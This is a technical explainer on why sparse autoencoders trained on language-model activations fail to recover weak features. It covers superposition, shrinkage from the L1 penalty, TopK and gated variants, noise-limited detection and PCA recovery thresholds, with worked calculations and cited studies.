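# Why sparse autoencoders miss weak features: signal, noise and the sparsity penalty

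## Sparse autoencoders and what makes a feature weak

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few separately meaningful parts. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. A sparse autoencoder does not capture everything the larger network represents, and it is most likely to miss concepts that have only a small effect on the network's activity.

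### Activations, directions and superposition

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, the activation vector x. The numbers explain little one at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their alternative, which most later work shares, takes a concept to be a direction in activation space and not a single coordinate. An activation is then approximately

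x ≈ c + Σᵢ mᵢfᵢ

where c is a constant offset, fᵢ is the unit-length direction of feature i, and mᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input, zero most of the time. "Feature" will always mean such a true direction in the network, as opposed to anything an autoencoder has learned.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than n features by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two on/off features share one number line, one as +1 and the other as −1. Reading positive values as one feature and negative values as the other fails only when both fire at once and cancel to zero. If each fires independently with probability p, that happens on p² of inputs, or one in 10,000 when p is 0.01.

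Sparse features can share space with little harm, but the sharing causes interference. A reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that is not perpendicular to it. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations whose features are known in advance, packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. The average feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

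### The autoencoder and its loss

Pulling such a mixture apart requires more parts than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues gave their autoencoders between 512 and 131,072 hidden units, called latents, for a layer of 512 neurons. An encoder computes the latents' activations a, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them:

a = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Da + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, D, b and c are all learned. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of W), which detects a feature, and a decoder direction (a column of D), which writes it into the reconstruction. A latent fires when a single dot product, between its encoder direction and the input, exceeds a threshold set by its bias. This simplicity is partly deliberate, because Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger sparse-coding algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

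Training minimises, on average over many activations,

L = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and its weight λ sets how strongly the loss discourages using them. If a feature is too weak, representing it would reduce the squared error by less than it would add to the penalty, so the autoencoder leaves it out. Decoder columns are fixed at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every column. Many papers, including Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, leave out the ½ on the squared error, so a λ of 0.1 in their formula corresponds to 0.05 in this one.

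Several newer designs choose the active latents without an L1 penalty. TopK keeps the k largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents, regardless of how large their values are. The average number of active latents per input is called L0.

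### Magnitude, firing rate and variance

Take a feature that is either off or on, fires on a fraction p of inputs, and has magnitude s when it does. Its contribution to the variance of the activations is

p(1−p)s²

and for independent features these contributions add up to the total variance, even where the directions overlap. A weak feature is one whose contribution is small. That can happen because s is small, because p is small, or both. (The factor p(1−p) also shrinks as p approaches 1, but a feature that is almost always on behaves like a constant, and the offset c takes up most of it.)

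Two features can be equally weak by this measure but differ in almost every other way. For illustration, suppose the rest of the activation acts as noise with standard deviation σ = 1 along any direction.

| | Rare feature | Faint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate p | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Magnitude s | 10 | 0.632 |
| Variance p(1−p)s² | 0.0999 | 0.0999 |
| Firings per million inputs | 1,000 | 500,000 |
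| Signal-to-noise ratio s/σ | 10 | 0.63 |

The rare feature is unmistakable when it fires, but it fires on only about one input in a training batch of 1,024. The faint feature is present in half the inputs of every batch, but it is so hard to detect on a single input that, with Gaussian noise, even someone who knew its direction exactly would be wrong about whether it was present about 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

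A feature can be weak because it is rare or because it is faint, so it helps to check which kind an experiment tests. SynthSAEBench and the data set in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) both test rarity far more than faintness. In SynthSAEBench, base firing rates run from 0.4 down to 0.0005, which changes the variance by a factor of roughly 480. Mean magnitudes run only from 5 to 4, which changes it by a factor of 1.6. In the *Sanity Checks* data set, firing rates vary by a factor of more than 10,000, while magnitudes cluster near 1.

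A concept's share of activation variance also changes with the inputs, because p, s and the variance of everything else depend on them. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction fitted to separate true statements from false ones in real models captures between 0.5% and 1% of activation variance on some tasks and 14% to 17% on others.

### Learning a direction and detecting a firing

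To capture a feature, an autoencoder must learn a latent whose decoder direction points along it. That latent must also fire on inputs where the feature is present and stay silent on others. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other.

Rarity and faintness also affect the two tasks differently. Suppose N inputs are labelled by whether they contain the feature, and its direction is estimated by subtracting the average activation without it from the average activation with it. Noise leaves an error in each coordinate with variance σ²/(N·p(1−p)), so the accuracy of the estimate depends on N·p(1−p)s²/σ². The directions of the rare and the faint feature in the table are then equally easy to estimate. With a million labelled inputs in 768 dimensions, either estimate would reach a cosine similarity of about 0.996 with the true direction. Detection on a single input depends mainly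 on s/σ, which more data does not raise. An autoencoder has no labels, which makes the faint feature harder to find than this calculation suggests, because the inputs that contain it do not stand out from those that lack it.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the gap between the two tasks in a toy network that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them and dropping 10. For features that matched a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.90, Bal checked whether the matching latent ever fired when the feature was present. The latent never fired for 2 of 22 features in a well-trained autoencoder and for 17 of 22 in a degraded one. One cause is the +1/−1 arrangement described earlier. The customary match ignores sign, so a latent that points along one member of such a pair also counts as a match for the other, but the ReLU holds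 it at zero whenever that other feature fires. In the degraded autoencoder, TopK selection also kept latents from firing. These proportions come from one small network and may not carry over to large ones, but the mechanism doesn't depend on unusual conditions.

### The scores and what they miss

The most common score concerns neither task directly. Explained variance is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

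where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always returning the mean.

Two scores measure how closely the learned directions match the true features, and both require knowing those features. Cosine recovery counts a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction passes a threshold. The threshold varies between papers (0.8 for Korznikov and colleagues, 0.90 for Bal), so their percentages are not directly comparable. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, ignoring sign, and reports the average over the pairs. An MCC well above zero can arise by chance, because in 100 dimensions the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of roughly a third with any given feature.

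The firing scores measure how well a latent works as a yes-or-no classifier of its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Accuracy would be useless because a latent that never fires is 99.9% accurate on a feature present with probability p = 0.001, even though its recall is zero.

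Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses MCC and F1 together because they measure these different things, and the two can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the firing magnitudes in their benchmark more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every autoencoder they tried. They attribute this to occasional very strong firings, which make a direction easier to find, and occasional very weak ones, which get lost in interference. Their best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised classifiers that they trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So, at least for those features, most of what the latents missed could still be recovered from the activations.

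An autoencoder can miss a feature entirely and still do well on most of these scores. Suppose there are 21 perpendicular features, each firing independently on a tenth of inputs. Twenty of them have s = 5 and contribute 0.09 × 25 = 2.25 each to the variance, 45 in all. The last has s = 0.5 and contributes 0.0225. An autoencoder with 20 latents that reproduces the strong features perfectly but misses the weak one explains 1 − 0.0225/45.0225, or 99.95%, of the variance. Its MCC is 1, because the average covers only as many pairs as there are latents, and its F1 averaged over latents is also 1. The omission shows up only when each feature is scored separately, because the weak feature then has a recall of zero. In the same way, the MCC leaves out three quarters of the features in SynthSAEBench's standard set-up, which has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features.

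Trained autoencoders show the same disconnect between reconstruction and recovery, though less cleanly. In the experiment with widely varying firing rates, Korznikov and colleagues gave the autoencoders the correct sparsity and as many latents as there were features. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. Because about 29% of the variance was left unexplained, this is not a clear example of good reconstruction with poor recovery. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports nearly perfect reconstruction across 200 synthetic runs, none of which recovered all the features. The learned directions typically had a best cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones. However, those autoencoders used about ten times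 as many latents per input as the data called for, and accurate reconstruction is easier without real sparsity.

Explained variance can also mislead in real language models, because a few enormous activations can dominate the total variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study models where such activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. One autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Those figures imply that all the other features together made up at most about 0.12% of the total, so nearly every feature in such a model is weak when measured by variance.

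### Faint in the activations, present in the behaviour

Missing low-variance directions matters because they can strongly affect a network's output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tests this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Keeping only the 64 highest-variance dimensions out of 768 preserves about 99% of the variance but raises the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 47 to 524. Keeping 256 dimensions preserves about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity is still 145. The paper argues that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and reconstruction error does not account for sensitivity.

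GPT-2 is an extreme case. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) finds the same collapse at GPT-2's final layer, but it also finds that in other models, where variance spreads over more directions, the rankings by variance and by effect on the output roughly coincide. All the models the paper covers, up to Qwen2.5-7B, still need 70–90% of their dimensions to behave almost normally. Deleting hundreds of dimensions at once also shows only that they matter jointly, not that any particular weak feature matters.

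Gurnee and colleagues, in an experiment summarised by Shi and colleagues, came closer to studying single concepts. They split a concept's activation pattern into a component built from directions that strongly affect the model's output words, and a remainder. The component held a median of 6–7% of the pattern's variance. When they swapped it for another concept's component, that concept appeared in the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The work relies on proprietary models and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

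A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the model's output. The same survey describes a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents on a cluster around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used only two latents there.

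Anyone who uses the latents to detect a known concept loses whatever information about it the autoencoder dropped. The latents are a function of the activation, so they cannot contain more about the concept than the activation does. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this as a reason why classifiers built on latents have failed to beat classifiers built on the raw activations. They still rate autoencoders highly for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for. A missing weak feature is harder to notice in that use because no one has a label for it.

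## How the L1 penalty shrinks and drops weak features

The L1 penalty can make a sparse autoencoder drop a weak feature even when there is no noise and features don't overlap. Suppose an on/off feature is perpendicular to all the others and has an ideal latent, whose decoder direction matches the feature and which detects exactly when the feature is present. The only thing left to learn is the latent's activation a on inputs where the feature fires with magnitude s.

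### The best activation for a single feature

On each of those inputs, the feature adds

½(s − a)² + λa, with a ≥ 0

to the loss. Raising a slightly lowers the squared error at a rate of s − a and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. It is worth raising a as long as s − a is larger than λ, so the best value is s − λ. If s is no larger than λ, raising a does not pay even from zero. Both cases fit in one formula:

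a = max(0, s − λ)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding, and it also appears in the LASSO, a regression method with an L1 penalty. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a network that learns to approximate LASSO solutions in a single pass.

Leaving the feature out costs ½s² per firing. Including it leaves an error of ½λ² and adds a penalty of λ(s − λ), which together come to λs − ½λ². The latent therefore saves

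½s² − λs + ½λ² = ½(s − λ)²

each time the feature fires. With λ = 1, three features of different strengths fare as follows.

| Magnitude s | Best activation a | Share of magnitude lost | Loss without the latent | Loss the latent saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 12.5 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0 |

The L1 penalty shrinks every surviving feature by the same amount, λ, so a feature of magnitude s loses a share λ/s, which is largest for the weakest features. The amount a latent reduces the loss falls even faster than the feature's magnitude. When λ = 1, a feature of magnitude 5 is about four times as strong as one of magnitude 1.2, but its latent reduces the loss 400 times as much per firing. An autoencoder without a latent for the weaker feature therefore has almost the same loss as one with it.

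The best activation a does not depend on the firing rate p. Averaged over all inputs, the saving from a latent is ½p(s − λ)², so rarity reduces the saving but does not determine whether there is one. The rare and faint features compared earlier contribute equal variance, but the penalty affects them differently. With λ = 1, the best activation is 9 for the rare feature (s = 10) and 0 for the faint one (s = 0.632).

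This calculation holds the offset c fixed, which is a good approximation unless the feature fires very often. If training can also adjust c, the offset moves slightly towards the feature, which makes up for some of the lost magnitude, and the threshold rises from λ to λ/(1 − p). This increases the threshold by about 1% when p = 0.01 and doubles it when p = 0.5.

For s = 0.8, the slope of the loss with respect to a is a + 0.2. This is positive at every allowed value of a, so during training gradient descent gradually lowers the activation to zero. If the latent comes to output zero on every input, it becomes a dead latent, and the reconstruction error can no longer reactivate it because a ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative.

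Real features often vary in magnitude, and the threshold applies to each firing separately. An encoder that points along the feature and has a bias of −λ computes max(0, s − λ) exactly. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) noted that a ReLU with a bias works as a one-sided version of this shrinking function. A feature that usually fires at 5 but occasionally at 0.8 would keep its latent, but the latent would miss its weak firings.

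These results assume that the decoder columns have a fixed length. If a column had length r, the latent would contribute u = ra to the reconstruction and the loss would be ½(s − u)² + (λ/r)u, so the effective penalty would be λ/r. With r = 10, the feature of magnitude 0.8 would be reconstructed as 0.7 instead of vanishing.

### Concepts spread over many latents

A concept that is strong overall can still fall below the threshold if many latents share it. Suppose a concept of magnitude s is an equal mix of k perpendicular directions, each with its own latent. Because squared lengths add up, each latent's share is s/√k, and the soft threshold applies to each share separately. With s = 5, k = 36 and λ = 1, each share is 5/6, or about 0.83. This is below λ, so no latent fires and the whole concept is lost, although a single latent pointing along the concept would have fired at 4.

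More generally, if k latents share a concept of magnitude s, its reconstruction has length s − λ√k, or zero once k reaches (s/λ)². With λ = 1, a concept of magnitude 5 has a reconstruction of length 3 if 4 latents share it, 1 if 16 do, and 0 if 25 or more do.

If the concept is always the same mix, however, the autoencoder can learn a latent that points along the mix. The L1 penalty favors this because one aligned latent can reproduce the concept exactly with an activation of 5, whereas 36 latents need a total of 30. Delisle and Tan make the same argument about the single dominant direction they study in language models. They point out that a TopK autoencoder lacks this pressure because it does not penalize magnitude. It can represent the direction equally well with several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel, as long as it stays within its limit on active latents. So under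 an L1 penalty, a strong concept is mainly at risk when its mix changes from one input to the next, because no single latent can then represent it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation to find out whether latents that respond to reasoning text represent the reasoning itself or just words that tend to accompany it, such as "wait". In the paper's model, an activation on reasoning text combines a cue, which always points in the same direction, with a random Gaussian vector, which stands for the reasoning. This vector is spread evenly over k other directions and has a typical length B. The autoencoder is given ideal conditions. It has a latent for every relevant direction, the latents are perpendicular to one another, and their activations are the best possible for each input.

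The cue then loses λ, like any other single feature. The reasoning part has a standard deviation of only B/√k along each direction, and only what exceeds λ survives. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of its squared length that the latents keep is at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√k/B

(Their loss omits the ½, so λ here equals their λ/2.) For fixed λ and B, this bound falls exponentially as k grows.

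For example, if the cue and the reasoning part both have length 5 and λ = 1, the cue keeps 64% of its squared length. The reasoning part keeps about 9.5% with k = 36, about 1.2% with k = 100, and less than 0.001% with k = 400. Some of it survives at k = 36, unlike in the equal mix, because random shares vary in size and about 8 of the 36 exceed the threshold on a typical input.

Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments on language models, and it makes strong assumptions. It fixes the latents in advance, so it does not describe what training would learn. It also assumes that the reasoning part points in a different direction on every input and averages to zero. The result therefore does not imply that a sparse autoencoder would miss a weak but consistent reasoning direction in a language model.

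They prove a similar result for TopK, where the suppression is much milder. If the autoencoder keeps K latents, the share it recovers is at most about (K/k)(2 ln(2k) + 2). This bound also goes to zero as k grows, but for K = 32 and k = 400 it is above 1 and therefore uninformative. By direct calculation, the 32 largest of 400 Gaussian shares hold about 38% of the squared length. An L1 penalty weak enough to activate the same 32 latents on average (λ ≈ 0.44) would keep only about 2%. Both rules select essentially the same latents here, so nearly all of the difference comes from shrinkage.

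### Measuring shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, applied this diagnosis to sparse autoencoders for language models. They derived the constant subtraction for a single feature and pointed out that features below the threshold would be lost completely. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the original activations.

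To undo some of the damage, they retrained the decoder without the penalty, together with a scaling factor for each latent. They left the encoder unchanged, so the same latents fired on the same inputs. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and removed 24% of the extra perplexity caused by running the language model on the reconstructions. Latents with weak activations needed larger scaling factors (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of activation strength), as expected from λ/s.

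But latents that fired more often also needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, whereas in the simple formula the factor does not depend on how often a latent fires. The adjustment for c does not explain this correlation, because the average latent in these autoencoders fired on less than 4% of inputs. Wright and Sharkey also left out latents that hardly ever fired, so their analysis covers features that the penalty had weakened but not those it had eliminated.

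Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a more direct test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They kept the decoder and each input's set of active latents fixed, and searched for the non-negative activations that minimise the squared error. If the encoder underestimates magnitudes, the new activations should be higher on average. The activations were higher in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders.

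Bal repeated the test on the toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions, comparing an L1 and a TopK autoencoder that each used about four latents per input.

| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in active magnitudes | +22.5% | −0.05% |
| Share of the reconstruction gap closed | 91.2% | 64.8% |

The evidence for shrinkage is that the L1 autoencoder's errors were mostly in one direction. The 91.2% is weaker evidence, because TopK also improved a lot even though it has no penalty to correct for. Re-optimising can only improve the reconstruction, and a single-pass encoder will get some magnitudes too high and others too low.

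Correcting the magnitudes does not undo all of the penalty's effects. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality between L1 and TopK autoencoders. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares a standard L1 autoencoder with a gated one that avoids shrinkage. They froze the standard autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions and trained only a scale and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the two designs. They concluded that the rest of the gap came from the gated autoencoder learning better directions.

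In the toy network, too, at about four active latents per input, Bal's TopK autoencoder recovered all 22 features that the network represents, while the L1 autoencoder recovered 77% on average. Simply lowering λ doesn't help. With λ about thirty times smaller, an L1 autoencoder used nearly 15 latents per input and recovered only 15% of the features, although it reconstructed the activations more accurately.

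### Selection without shrinkage

A standard encoder uses one number to set both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed gated autoencoders, in which a gate determines whether the latent fires and a second calculation sets how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the reconstructed magnitudes. In their experiments, the reconstructions had about the right length on average.

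The gate still has a threshold, though. Because its only output is on or off, it gets no useful gradient from the main reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train it on a squared error of its own plus the L1 penalty, which is the standard loss again. For a single isolated feature, the gate's internal value settles at s − λ, and the gate stays closed if s is below λ. A feature of magnitude 1.2 now comes back at full strength, but one of magnitude 0.8 is still lost. (Chaudhry and colleagues adapt the penalty to each latent instead, nearly removing it for consistently active latents and raising it for inactive ones.)

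JumpReLU autoencoders can replace the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty μ for each active latent. Using a latent at full magnitude then reduces the reconstruction loss by ½s² and adds μ to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss if s is greater than √(2μ). Setting μ = ½ puts the threshold at 1, the same as for an L1 penalty with λ = 1. TopK has no fixed threshold and keeps the k largest latents on each input. The table shows what each rule returns for the three features from before. For TopK, it assumes that all three fire together and that k = 2.

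| Rule | Condition for firing | s = 5 | s = 1.2 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | s > λ | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gated, λ = 1 | s > λ | 5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Fixed cost, μ = ½ | s > √(2μ) | 5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| TopK, two latents | s among the two largest | 5 | 1.2 | 0 |

All four rules drop the weakest feature, but only the L1 penalty distorts the ones that remain. The fixed penalty also eliminates the concept that 36 latents share equally, because each share would reduce the reconstruction loss by only about 0.35 while adding a penalty of 0.5.

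Under TopK, whether a weak feature is kept depends on which other features are active. If the feature of magnitude 1.2 is absent, the one of magnitude 0.8 takes its place and is reconstructed at full magnitude. If two stronger features fire alongside the feature of magnitude 5, even the one of magnitude 1.2 is lost. Gao and colleagues see it as an advantage that TopK effectively sets small activations to zero, because this makes the latents' remaining activations easier to interpret. That is reasonable if small activations are mostly noise, but TopK also removes genuine weak activations.

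BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of active latents vary between inputs, so a weak feature does not have to outrank the others on its own input. After training, BatchTopK applies one estimated threshold to all latents, whereas JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests that this is why JumpReLU works better when many latents are active, since a shared threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

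In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to test whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In an autoencoder that keeps 128 latents, those closest to the TopK cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Rare latents, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, were often near the cutoff.

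When Huang and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active when the text was paraphrased fell from 0.645 to 0.497. They attribute this drop to crowding among the extra latents, whose scores are so close that a small change in wording can reorder them.

Part of the fall may also come from the definition of the measure, which only counts latents that were active on the original text. A larger allowance adds marginal firings that a smaller one would have left out. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that some rare latents may respond to the wording itself. Those latents should switch off when the wording changes.

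## How noise hides a weak feature

In the calculations for the L1 penalty, we assumed that each latent fires exactly when its feature is present. In practice, a latent fires when the dot product of the activation and the latent's encoder direction exceeds a threshold. That dot product also includes everything else in the activation that lies along that direction, which can contribute more than a weak feature does.

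### Where the noise comes from

Most of what counts as noise for one latent is signal from other features. Very little of it is random, because a language model given the same text computes the same activations every time, apart from small rounding errors. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds values near 1 by at most about 0.004.

The published settings of SynthSAEBench are enough for a rough estimate of superposition noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their activations an average length of 28 in 768 dimensions, to match one layer of the small language model Pythia-160m. If a vector of length 28 points in no particular direction, its component along any one direction has a typical size of

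28/√768 ≈ 1.0

Adding up each feature's contribution gives about the same answer. On average, 34 features fire on each input. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so a feature firing at a strength of 5 adds roughly ±0.18 along any other feature's direction. The squares of independent contributions add, so the typical total is √34 × 0.18, or about 1.05.

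Features in the benchmark have mean magnitudes of 4 to 5, so a typical firing has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 to 5. Some firings are much weaker. About one feature in six has a magnitude with a standard deviation above 1, and a feature with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has a magnitude below 2 in about 2% of its firings.

This noise estimate depends on how many features fire together and how many dimensions they share, and the total number of features barely affects it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built versions of the benchmark with 256 to 1,536 dimensions. If the activations keep the same length, the noise falls from 1.75 in the narrowest version to 0.71 in the widest.

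An autoencoder could in principle account for interference from features it has learned, but not from structure that none of its latents represent. In SynthSAEBench's standard set-up, which has only 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own. Real networks may also contain concepts that do not correspond to a single direction, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their benchmark leaves out. Because the length of 28 comes from a real layer, the estimate σ ≈ 1 roughly accounts for such structure in that layer. The magnitudes of 4 to 5, however, are a design choice.

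### Detecting a firing

Suppose that the reading z along a feature's direction is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, centred on s when the feature is present and on 0 when it is absent. A detector makes the fewest errors if it fires whenever presence is the more probable explanation of z, that is, when

p · exp(−(z − s)²/2σ²) > (1 − p) · exp(−z²/2σ²)

Taking logarithms and solving for z gives the threshold

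t = s/2 + (σ²/s) · ln((1 − p)/p)

For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, with σ = 1, this detector performs as follows (an illustrative calculation).

| Magnitude s | Threshold t | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.42 | 94% | 97% |
| 3 | 3.03 | 49% | 80% |
| 2 | 3.30 | 10% | 67% |
| 1 | 5.10 | 0.002% | 55% |

As s falls from 5 to 2, the feature goes from nearly always detectable to mostly undetectable. At s = 1, the detector catches about one firing in 47,000, so it makes almost exactly as many errors as a detector that never fires.

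The first term of the threshold, s/2, is the midpoint between the signal's values when the feature is absent and when it is present. The second term raises the threshold when the feature is rare. With s = 2 and the threshold at the midpoint, 16% of the inputs without the feature would set off the detector. Since those inputs make up 99% of all inputs, there would be about 19 false alarms for every correct detection. Raising the threshold removes more false alarms than correct detections until it reaches t.

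Each tenfold drop in firing rate raises the threshold by about 2.3σ²/s, so rarity lowers recall most for weak features. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, recall at s = 5 drops from 99% to 87%, but at s = 2 it drops from 84% to 0.7%. But under the L1 penalty alone, the firing rate has almost no effect on whether a feature survives.

An autoencoder, however, minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty, not the number of detection errors, and it has to reconstruct the noise along a feature's direction as well as the feature. For a single latent with an L1 penalty, the best activation is max(0, z − λ), whether z comes from the feature or from interference. The threshold is therefore λ for every latent, regardless of s and p.

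A low λ produces many false firings. With λ = σ = 1, a latent would fire on 16% of inputs through noise alone, or about 650 false firings per input across 4,096 latents. With λ = 3, the number falls to between 5 and 6. But at that threshold, a latent for a feature with s = 2 and p = 0.01 would have a recall of 16%. For a feature with s = 1 and the same p, recall would be 2%, and only about 15% of the latent's firings would be correct.

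TopK has a similar problem, because noise can fill the available places. Among 4,096 readings of pure noise, the 34th largest is about 2.4σ. A TopK autoencoder that keeps 34 latents would therefore miss a feature of magnitude 2σ about two thirds of the time, even on inputs where no other feature fires.

This model may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the encoder reads the activation exactly along the feature's direction. An encoder direction can instead tilt away from the features that interfere most often, which loses a little signal but removes more noise. The supervised classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on their benchmark can also tilt, and they reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.955 for the simple detector at s = 5 and p = 0.01. Tilting may explain part of the difference. The benchmark's hierarchy may explain another part, because some features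 can fire only when a "parent" feature does, so the parent's activity is additional evidence.

### Finding the direction from many inputs

A direction that is invisible on any single input can still emerge from many inputs together. The earlier estimate of how accurately this can be done relied on labelled inputs. Without labels, the best-understood method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every direction, and one feature adds p(1−p)s² along its own. Its relative variance is

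ℓ = p(1−p)s²/σ²

With n independent samples in d dimensions, PCA can pick up the feature's direction only if

ℓ > √(d/n)

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the largest variance in the sample separates from the rest at this point. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and they conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, give the real-valued result, which later work established, along with the accuracy above the threshold. The squared cosine similarity between PCA's leading direction and the true one approaches

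(1 − d/(nℓ²)) / (1 + d/(nℓ))

as n and d grow in proportion. Below the threshold, it approaches zero.

The threshold exists because PCA searches over all directions, and in a finite sample some direction will have high variance by chance. With 10,000 samples of pure noise in 768 dimensions, the highest-variance direction has about 63% more variance than the average one. With 200 million samples, it has only 0.4% more.

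For a feature with p = 0.01 in 768 dimensions, s/σ must exceed about 5.3 with 10,000 samples, 1.7 with a million, and 0.44 with 200 million, the number Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to train their autoencoders. The number of samples needed grows with the fourth power of σ/s, so a feature half as strong needs 16 times as much data. The next table shows the cosine similarity that PCA would reach and the recall of the error-minimising detector.

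| s/σ | Recall on single inputs | Cosine, 10,000 samples | Cosine, 1 million | Cosine, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

With enough data, PCA can find the direction of the feature with s/σ = 1 almost exactly, but the detector would miss nearly every firing.

The formulas also imply that finding a feature without labels takes more samples. The rare and faint features from the first section both have ℓ ≈ 0.1, so PCA finds nothing until it has about 77,000 samples. With that many labelled samples, the difference between the averages would already have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true direction.

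The threshold is only a rough guide for autoencoders. The formula assumes that noise is equally strong in all directions, but it isn't. In SynthSAEBench, the most frequent features add a variance of about 6 along their directions, whereas the rarest add about 0.008, so PCA's leading directions will mostly follow the frequent features. PCA's directions are also perpendicular to one another, so there can be at most 768 of them, and they cannot match thousands of overlapping features no matter how much data there is. Activations from the same text are also not independent, so 200 million tokens carry less information than the formula assumes.

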